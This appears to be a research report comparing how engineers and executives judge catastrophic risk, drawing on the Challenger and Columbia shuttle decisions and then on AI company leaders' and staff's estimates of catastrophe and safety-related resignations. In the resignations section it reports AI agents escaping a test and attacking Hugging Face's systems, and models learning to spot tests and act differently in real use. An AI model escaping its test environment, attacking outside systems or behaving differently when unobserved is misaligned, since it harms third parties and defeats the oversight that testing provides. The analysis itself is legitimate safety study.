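Nobody ran such a test at NASA, and the evidence on Columbia is mixed. On the afternoon of January 22, hours after the cancellation, Austin warned Ham, in answer to her question, that foam could cause enough damage to destroy part of the shuttle's structure during reentry. Ham therefore knew of the general danger. She had also said the day before that "there is not much we can do about it", a judgment that better reporting might not have changed. But she apparently did not know how little confidence the engineers analyzing the strike had in their reassuring result without pictures.

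On January 29, William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight, discussed an offer of military images with a safety official. He accepted the offer, but only as a low priority that must not interfere with the mission, because Ham's team had concluded that the strike was not a safety issue. The military never took the pictures. Readdy based his judgment on a conclusion that had lost most of its uncertainty in a three-minute summary five days earlier.

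## Why do executives draw different conclusions from the same evidence?

Decision makers sometimes hear a warning in full and still disagree with it. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers spent more than two hours discussing the same charts about the booster seals and reached opposite conclusions.

### The teleconference

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall to 18°F overnight. Morton Thiokol's engineers in Utah predicted 29°F at launch time. They faxed their charts to NASA, and at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time they began a conference call with managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters.

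Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold, stiff O-ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Each joint had two rings, but it opened slightly as pressure built up in the motor, so if the first ring sealed too late, the second might no longer be touching the metal. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had left jet-black soot between the rings. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature.

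George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the reasoning but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. The data were also mixed. Gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, while four motors Thiokol had fired on the ground at 47°F to 52°F had not leaked.

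Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they realized they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Four vice presidents agreed to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

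The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Marshall's managers denied applying pressure. They said they had asked hard questions, as they would at any review, and had not known that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

### The chart nobody drew

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, points out that neither side plotted seal damage against temperature for every flight. The participants mostly argued over two flights, at 53°F and 75°F, though the full record was much clearer.

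| Launch temperature | Flights | Flights with problems in these seals |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| Below 63°F | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with problems. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because whoever chose the cutoff between warm and cold had already seen the results. The record also contained no flight within 20 degrees of the forecast, so the engineers could not use it to estimate how likely the seals were to fail at 29°F. But they could have used it to answer Mulloy's objection that damage occurred at all temperatures. Thiokol's engineers reached the right conclusion but argued for it poorly, which made it easier for the managers to disagree.

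### Years of agreement

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch as a case of misconduct, expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. Thirteen months in, she discovered that the actions she had identified as violations followed NASA's rules (*Theorizing disaster*, 2004).

For example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious seal damage in 1985, and Mulloy waived it before each remaining flight. The commissioners thought he had ignored a rule, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after an extra engineering review. They were also shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle.

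Vaughan reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters and found a repeating sequence. Engineers would find damage, treat it as a possible danger, analyze it and conclude that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that conclusion became a precedent for accepting more damage. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the charts that justified earlier flights. As late as August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the shuttle could safely keep flying while they improved the joint.

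Vaughan also thinks the hearings exaggerated the split between engineers and managers. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. NASA was also able to delay launches. The same booster engineers had earlier obtained a two-month delay, and the shuttle flight before Challenger's had been postponed seven times.

Some evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. She reads Boisjoly's 1985 warning of a "catastrophe" as routine language, because NASA used the word as an official category for hundreds of parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of "loss of human life" and demanded immediate action. That October, the manager of Thiokol's seal task force opened a memo with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. These engineers did not think the problem was routine, although their formal presentations in January 1986 did not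 say that the joint was too dangerous to fly. Boisjoly himself objected to Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

It is also less certain that everyone followed the reporting rules. *The Challenger Accident* says that Marshall apparently never told the shuttle program office in Houston about the launch constraint, although Marshall was supposed to report problems with the most critical parts. Its managers may not have knowingly broken a rule, because they did not consider the seals dangerous and NASA had loosened its reporting requirements in 1983.

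The record supports Vaughan's account of the years before the launch and the commission's account of the final half hour. Engineers and managers had accepted the damage together, but in the private discussion in Utah four vice presidents overruled engineers who were still arguing against the launch. Schedule pressure matters in both accounts. The commission concluded that it pushed managers to override a warning, while Vaughan argues that years of tight budgets and schedules had already shaped what both groups considered a normal risk.

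### Near misses that feel like successes

Engineers could not monitor the O-rings during a flight, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) explains. They found the damage only after recovering the boosters, when they already knew the shuttle had survived it.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports that people tend to judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterward. In one experiment, volunteers had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover on a day with a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm. They learned that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of those who read this chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

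Both groups still put the chance of failure at 40%, even though surviving several storms could be a good reason to think that the stated risk was too high. The near misses seem to have changed how much risk people would accept rather than their estimate of it. A manager could believe an engineer's number and still feel comfortable launching. The experiment involved a simulated rover and no lives, so the effect may be smaller when people face a real disaster.

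Near misses do not always reassure people. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people made riskier choices when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can make them more careful. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina, but the researchers found no sign that this made residents less willing to evacuate for the second.

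### Risk as something to master

In 1987 March and Shapira reviewed what managers say about risk and how they handle it. Managers paid little attention to probability estimates and focused on whether they would meet important performance targets. They also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. A gambler has to accept the odds, whereas managers believed they could improve theirs with skill and information.

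A manager who thinks this way may take "1 in 100" to mean the risk before anyone has worked on the problem. That is often sensible, because engineers do fix things, but a fix can create false confidence. After the serious seal damage in 1985, NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak test that had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty ring, and they decided to raise the pressure. The following month, their experts listed higher test pressure among the causes of seal erosion, because it could blow holes in the protective putty.

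Targets also affected what managers paid attention to. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time each day on the parachutes than on the seals. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster, whereas eroded seals had so far cost very little.

Engineers as well as managers like to believe that they can control a risk, and Thiokol's engineers had helped devise the repairs that reassured everyone. March and Shapira's findings do not show that managers are more prone to this belief than engineers.

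### When denial spreads

People may also avoid a conclusion because it is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a team that receives bad news about a shared project. Each member can accept the news or explain it away. Denial keeps them hopeful until the outcome arrives, but it also leads them to continue a project they should abandon.

Denial tends to spread when it harms other people. If a colleague's denial will make your losses worse, the bad news is more frightening and you have more reason to look away from it. You can face the news more easily when the colleague's denial still does you some good, because the news is then less bad for you.

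Let H be the value of the team's work if the news is good and L its value if the news is bad. Let q be the probability of good news and a the share of each member's payoff that depends on that member's own work. A team can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

and if its members' desire to feel hopeful is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose q is 0.9, H is 10 and a is 0.2. If persisting after bad news is very damaging, with L at −5, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 4, so the condition holds. If L is only −1, the two sides are 1.1 and 0.8, and it fails. In this example, the more harmful mistake is the one that a whole team can talk itself into.

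Leaders usually affect their subordinates' futures more than the reverse, so subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial. The model therefore explains why an entire organization might be wrong, as in Vaughan's account, better than it explains why engineers and executives disagree. The two groups could still disagree if the engineers depended less on the project, perhaps because they could easily find other jobs.

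The evidence for wishful thinking comes mostly from studies of individuals. In one experiment that Bénabou cites, researchers assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. Their price predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. Bénabou acknowledges that there was no comparable formal study of a whole firm or market.

### Who gets the rewards and the blame

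Thiokol's contract rewarded low costs and on-time delivery more than safety. According to a sociologist quoted in *The Challenger Accident*, the company could earn up to 14% of the contract's value for the first two, but at most 1% for its safety record. NASA was also looking for a second supplier of boosters, which gave Thiokol's managers another reason to please their customer. Marshall's managers replied that Thiokol faced a large penalty if a launch failed. But the penalty would come only after a disaster, while a delay would be visible at once.

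Suppose a delay costs $10 million and would remove the risk of an accident costing $5 billion. Launching without the delay makes sense for the organization if that risk is below 1 in 500. Now suppose each dollar lost to a delay hurts the manager's career ten times as much as each dollar lost to an accident. Launching would then be better for the manager's career at any risk below 1 in 50, even if the manager's estimate of the risk were perfectly accurate.

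Promotion could strengthen the effect. Suppose half of a company's managers are bold and finish 90% of their projects on time, with a 1% chance of disaster on each. The other half are cautious and have no disasters, but finish only 60% on time. If the company promotes everyone who completes three projects on time without a disaster, about 77% of those promoted will be bold. Everyone promoted will have a spotless record, which they may take as proof of good judgment. This example shows only how a company could fill its top ranks with optimists without meaning to. To find out whether companies do, researchers would have to compare managers' early risk estimates with their later promotions.

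### The case for the executive

Engineers' incentives can be distorted too. In the same example, suppose an engineer bears 1% of the cost of an accident but only 0.1% of the cost of a delay. The engineer would personally do best to oppose any launch with a risk above 1 in 5,000, including one with a risk of 1 in 1,000 that was worth making. A specialist who approves a part that fails may face an inquiry, but few people will ask who caused an unnecessary delay.

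A specialist also sees only part of the system. Vaughan reports that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same danger category as the booster seals. Even if the engineers for each part mistakenly objected to only one launch in 100, almost every launch could face an objection. Someone has to decide which objections matter, and money spent on one part is not available for another.

Stopping can also create dangers elsewhere. If an airline grounds its planes, some passengers will drive, which is more dangerous per mile. If a country closes a nuclear plant, it may burn more coal. Leaders of AI companies often argue that if they pause, a less careful competitor will take the lead. An executive may have to weigh such dangers against one engineer's concern, and would be wrong to consider only the accident the company would be blamed for.

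Finally, evidence is often incomplete when a decision is due. Mason said the decision came down to judgment because there wasn't enough data to quantify the effect of the cold. Boisjoly thought the managers had decided wrongly, but he agreed that they were entitled to make the decision after hearing an engineer's advice.

These are good reasons to let executives make the final decision, but much weaker reasons for launching Challenger that morning. Marshall's managers could reasonably doubt that 53°F was the right limit, but that doubt did not justify launching at 29°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood their objection but could not see why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for.

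The managers also relied on the second ring. Mulloy expected that any gas leaking past the first ring would do so before the joint opened, while the second could still seal. Tests of a full-scale ring at 30°F gave this some support, though they did not use a real joint. But in 1982 NASA had stopped classifying the second ring as a dependable backup. In 1985 tests, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, so the managers had an option between launching at dawn temperatures and waiting until April.

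### Telling bias from priorities

An executive whose priorities differ from the engineers' can agree with them about the danger and still decide to proceed, while a biased executive will tend to underestimate the danger whenever stopping is inconvenient. To tell these two cases apart, an organization has to record the executive's estimate of the risk separately from how much risk the executive will accept.

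| What to check | Sign of bias | Sign of different priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate before and after learning what a delay would cost | It falls as the cost rises | It stays the same, though the decision may change |
| A risk limit set before the test results arrive | It rises after bad results | It changes only if the costs or benefits do |
| Response to equally strong good and bad results | Accepts the good ones and questions the bad ones | Examines both in the same way |
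| Estimates for minor failures, which happen often enough to count | Consistently too low | About right |

Personal choices can also show what executives believe. Bénabou cites a study in which managers who worked in mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than lawyers or financial analysts in other fields. This suggests that they believed their own optimism and were not simply gambling with other people's money. But a sincere executive can still be wrong, and one who refuses to fly on a new rocket may simply have a lower tolerance for personal risk.

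By these standards, bias seems to explain the Marshall managers' judgment better than a willingness to accept greater danger. Mulloy said the risk was essentially the same as on earlier flights with seal damage, which is a claim about probability. He did not argue that the launch was worth the extra risk from the cold. His project had also accepted increasingly serious damage over the years. This does not prove motivated thinking, since poor statistics could also have misled him, and nobody asked him to estimate the risk under different schedules.

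Lund's reversal is harder to classify. He told the commission that NASA's questions had led Thiokol to look for proof that the motor would fail, but said "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". So he may have changed the standard of proof without changing his mind about the danger. If someone had recorded his risk estimate before and after the private discussion, investigators could have checked whether it changed.

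## Do leaders of AI companies give lower odds of catastrophe than their staff?

The few public estimates from frontier AI companies don't show leaders giving lower odds of catastrophe than their staff. Two chief executives have put the chance that AI goes badly wrong between 10% and 25%, and the best-known figure from a current employee is "more than 10%". A team leader at Anthropic has written that more senior employees tend to be more worried. At NASA, by contrast, managers put the risk of losing a shuttle a thousand times lower than some engineers did. But the AI estimates cover different events and periods, and nobody appears to have published a survey of a frontier company's staff broken down by rank.

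### The numbers on record

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his best-known estimate of the odds of catastrophe in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave his at a 2024 summit in Saudi Arabia. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, includes Musk's estimate in a collection of leaders' statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), posted his in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his to The New York Times soon after leaving the company in 2024.

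| Who | When | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (leader) | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Musk (leader) | 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None given |
| Hubinger (staff) | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Kokotajlo (former staff) | June 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None given |

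Amodei and Hubinger may agree completely, even though Amodei's 25% is more than twice Hubinger's 10%. Suppose Hubinger meant exactly 10%. If Amodei thinks extinction makes up 40% of his chance of a really bad outcome, he also puts extinction at 10%. The different periods could also explain the gap, because a constant risk of 10% per decade adds up to 25% in about 27 years. Hubinger also gave only a minimum, so he could have had 11% or 60% in mind.

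It's also unclear how bad an outcome would have to be to count as going "really, really badly". Windows Central reported that Amodei gave the figure in a conversation that also covered mass job losses. Journalists have since attached his numbers to different events. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes his range of 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives the same range for "a catastrophic outcome". Someone comparing news stories could easily overestimate how likely executives think extinction is.

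Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have warned of extreme dangers but don't seem to have given numerical odds. In 2023 they and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis has said that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Altman's tone has varied more. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", which taken literally means odds above 50%. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of far more powerful AI would "feel impressive but manageable". In 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

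Leaders of some other large companies have sounded much less worried. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, suggested that the biggest risk could be missing out on AI. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, dismissed the existential danger as "complete B.S."

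Researchers who compared Meta's leaders with Anthropic's staff would therefore probably find the shuttle pattern, with leaders giving lower odds of catastrophe, but they might well find the opposite if they compared Anthropic's leaders with Meta's staff. To measure the effect of rank, they would have to compare people within the same company.

### Does worry increase with rank?

The only direct statement about rank comes from Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how people can oversee AI systems. In the public discussion of Coxon's resignation, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports.

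If Marks is right, AI companies reverse the shuttle pattern. The people who can stop a training run would be the most worried, and dissent would more often come from junior employees who give lower odds. Better reporting to leaders would do little to alarm them, because they would already be alarmed.

But this is very weak evidence for such a large claim. Marks gave no numbers and didn't say how many colleagues he meant. He was writing in a personal capacity, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He referred to AI developers in general, but he works at a company unusually preoccupied with the danger. People who share his concerns may also be more likely to discuss them with him.

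A "senior" employee at an AI company may be an experienced researcher with no power to delay a product, rather than an executive. At Thiokol, Boisjoly was an experienced seal specialist, so someone there could truthfully have said that the more senior engineers were more worried about the joint, even though four vice presidents overruled them.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, leaders' public estimates are lower than what they believe. But the claim covers senior researchers too, so correcting for it might raise the estimates of both leaders and staff. Nobody outside the companies can check what people said in private.

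He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well. OpenAI's leaders had warned days earlier that AI was entering a dangerous phase, so his description, though only one former employee's impression, would fit a company where the leaders worry more than the staff.

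*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) describes how several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported Coxon's warning. Their support shows that he wasn't alone, but not how common his view is. Colleagues who thought the danger was tiny had less reason to post about it, and might have found it awkward to do so that week.

Signed statements are slightly better evidence than posts. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. These companies employ many thousands of people, so a far smaller share of ordinary staff signed than of these leaders.

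That difference fits what Marks wrote, but it could have other explanations. Organizers of open letters usually seek famous signers, while a new employee may never see the letter or may worry about signing it. Someone could also support the letter's call for the ability to slow down even if they thought a catastrophe fairly unlikely.

### The nearest surveys

Conjecture, a small AI safety company, came closest to measuring what one company's staff believed when it surveyed its employees in April 2023 and received 23 responses. It reported that the median respondent gave a 70% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median rose to 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse.

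Conjecture didn't break the survey answers down by rank. But one commenter on the results recalled that the company's founder put the odds of doom at about 90%, and argued that organizations attract people who share their leader's views, perhaps in a milder form. If so, the survey mostly measured who had wanted to work at Conjecture. The commenter thought similar numbers from Facebook employees would be much stronger evidence.

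Surveys of AI safety researchers cover multiple organizations but have the same problem. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

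Estimates in that survey differed widely by employer. The median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. No respondents said they worked at DeepMind. The OpenAI figure is one of the few from inside a frontier company, but it covers only people who already studied these risks, and it doesn't separate managers from other staff.

Another survey at about the same time drew 75 responses from a partly overlapping group and found a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. It counted misuse as well as accidents, which should have made its figure higher. But it did not go to OpenAI or DeepMind, and a much smaller share of its respondents worked at MIRI. Its list of possible answers also had 14 choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. If the choice of respondents and the layout of a question can change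 a median this much, we would learn very little about the effect of rank by comparing one company's executives with another company's engineers.

In a February 2026 survey, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. They were attending a summit on existential risk, so most had presumably already concluded that the danger was serious. They were also leaders of a field rather than of frontier companies, and the survey had no junior staff to compare them with. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so combining the two outcomes hides a difference of opinion.

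Occupation may explain some of what looks like an effect of rank. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked whether they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least worried people also knew the least about AI safety research. Only 21% of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

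If a company's early employees were mostly safety researchers and it later hired many ordinary software engineers, worry would increase with seniority there even if promotion changed no one's opinion. Field's survey can't show whether this happened at Anthropic. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the safety researchers were a small group who came mostly from a single fellowship program. Knowledge of safety research might make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it.

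### Are these numbers just guesses?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun agrees that all such estimates are wild guesses, but he says an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

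Survey answers give the critics some support. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer was 10% when the question asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI and this causing the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Many respondents probably had only a vague sense of danger, and the wording of the question affected the number they gave.

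Anthropic's leaders and staff could agree on the odds of catastrophe because they share habits of speech rather than evidence. Axios points out that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for being very uncertain about an unprecedented technology. People who talk to one another may also settle on the same round numbers, as NASA's managers seem to have done with 1 in 100,000.

Some critics object to estimating the odds of catastrophe at all because they think speculation about extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Others want evidence instead of odds. The journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon had offered no "actual proof and receipts" of negligence, Fortune (2026) reported.

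If the numbers are guesses, nobody can use them to decide whether leaders or staff are closer to the truth. For the shuttle, the flight record eventually made that kind of judgment possible. The guesses can still be used to compare how worried people are. A chief executive whose gut feeling is 25% and an engineer whose gut feeling is 1% would probably disagree about many decisions, even if neither could defend their number.

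### Why would a leader give a high number?

The simplest explanation is that some leaders believe their own warnings. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman made his remark about the end of the world before he and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Neither had an AI company of his own to promote at the time. These early statements don't prove that either man feels the same way now, but they make it hard to argue that the warnings began as advertising.

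People who fear AI may also be especially likely to start companies that try to make it safe. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that they created the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Someone who thought the danger was negligible would have little reason to found such a company, but might later take a well-paid job there.

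This could produce the pattern Marks described even if nobody learns anything new while rising to a leadership role. Suppose half of the people who might work in AI put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 20%. If the worried half are nine times as likely to found a safety-focused company, its founders' estimates will average about 18%. If they are only twice as likely to join it later as employees, the staff's estimates will average 14%. The founders would be more worried than the staff even though both groups had seen the same evidence.

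Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations, and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Altman's record fits part of this criticism. In 2023, when he was warning about extinction, he asked senators for federal licensing and outside audits. By 2025 he sounded more optimistic and told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. But someone who sincerely came to think the risk was lower would also want less regulation, so the change doesn't show whether his view of the risk or his view of regulation shifted first.

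The chief executives of Google and Meta mostly played the danger down, which suggests that frightening people isn't simply a good way to sell AI. But their companies' interests weren't identical to those of the AI companies whose leaders gave warnings. Meta was giving away the weights of its models, which strict licensing could have made difficult, and both companies had large businesses that didn't depend on seeming close to superhuman AI.

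Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears in public also counts against the marketing explanation, since an advertiser would play them up. He says he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation because he left before his shares vested. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had some financial interest in the industry.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public partly tested whether its leaders would repeat the warning where a misleading statement could have legal consequences. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out in September that the company would have to describe the risk to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In its filing, made public on October 26, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared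 this concern.

This was not a very demanding test. Companies routinely list every danger they can think of, because shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk that management hid than over one it exaggerated. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. News coverage of Anthropic's filing mentions no odds of catastrophe that leaders would have to defend. The company was also reportedly seeking a valuation close to $2 trillion, so years of warnings had not scared investors away.

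A high p(doom) also creates few problems for a leader inside the company. NASA officials had practical reasons to prefer a low number, because a high one would have made it harder to leave off the explosive charges or launch the Galileo probe. AI companies' safety frameworks, by contrast, base decisions on tests for dangerous capabilities, not on the chief executive's p(doom), so Amodei could raise his figure from 25% to 35% without having to cancel a training run.

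The closest equivalent to the shuttle figures would be the chance that a particular model causes a defined disaster within a year or so of its release. Leaders would have more reason to understate that number, because a high one would be an argument for delaying a product. Nairobi Law Monthly reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about AI that could soon improve itself. A p(doom) can't show whether Anthropic's executives and engineers agree about how low the risk from the company's next model is.

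## What do employees who leave AI companies over safety object to?

Most people who have left AI companies over safety since October 2024 have objected to what the companies do about a danger that both sides acknowledge. Employees who resign over safety rarely say that their leaders underestimate the danger. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI that month, after leading a team that prepared for much more capable AI, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for it, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

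### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

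Daniel Kokotajlo had left a few weeks earlier. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence but not ready for it. The company defines artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems able to do the most economically valuable work. He also described a chilling effect on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks. He estimated a 70% chance of catastrophe. OpenAI's leaders have given no comparable figure, so in his case the two sides may also have disagreed about the odds.

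### Three resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. He had studied why chatbots flatter their users and developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. In February he resigned in a letter warning that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one (Hawley, 2026, *A 'World in Peril'*).

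Sharma wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026) and of how hard it was to let values govern actions. The American Bazaar read this as a hint that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its public statements. But Sharma said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, and he named no decision that the pressure had changed, so it's hard to know what Anthropic could have done to keep him.

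Jacob Coxon's complaint in September was more definite. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. Calcalist reported that he thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might eventually be needed to prevent a global race.

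Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

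Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote in The Atlantic that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Trial and error works well when the damage is small enough to repair. If each year a company has half as many failures but the average failure is three times as harmful, total harm still grows by half every year.

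Robinson's main example came from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted AI companies to use several layers of protection, as nuclear plants do, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

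But safeguards often don't fail independently. At Fukushima, a single tsunami overwhelmed several of them. Robinson himself warned that AI models are getting better at detecting when people are testing them and might behave differently in real use. A model that can do this could pass three tests as easily as one, so a company would need different kinds of safeguards, not just more tests.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security for its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That same week, the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. This counts somewhat against Robinson's description of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", since it shows that a bad test result could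 stop a launch.

### Five kinds of complaint

These complaints differ in how easily anyone could check them.

| Complaint | Who made it | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few resources for safety | Leike | Records of the computing power safety teams received |
| Haste | Leike, Coxon, Robinson | Safety checks that staff skipped or shortened before a launch |
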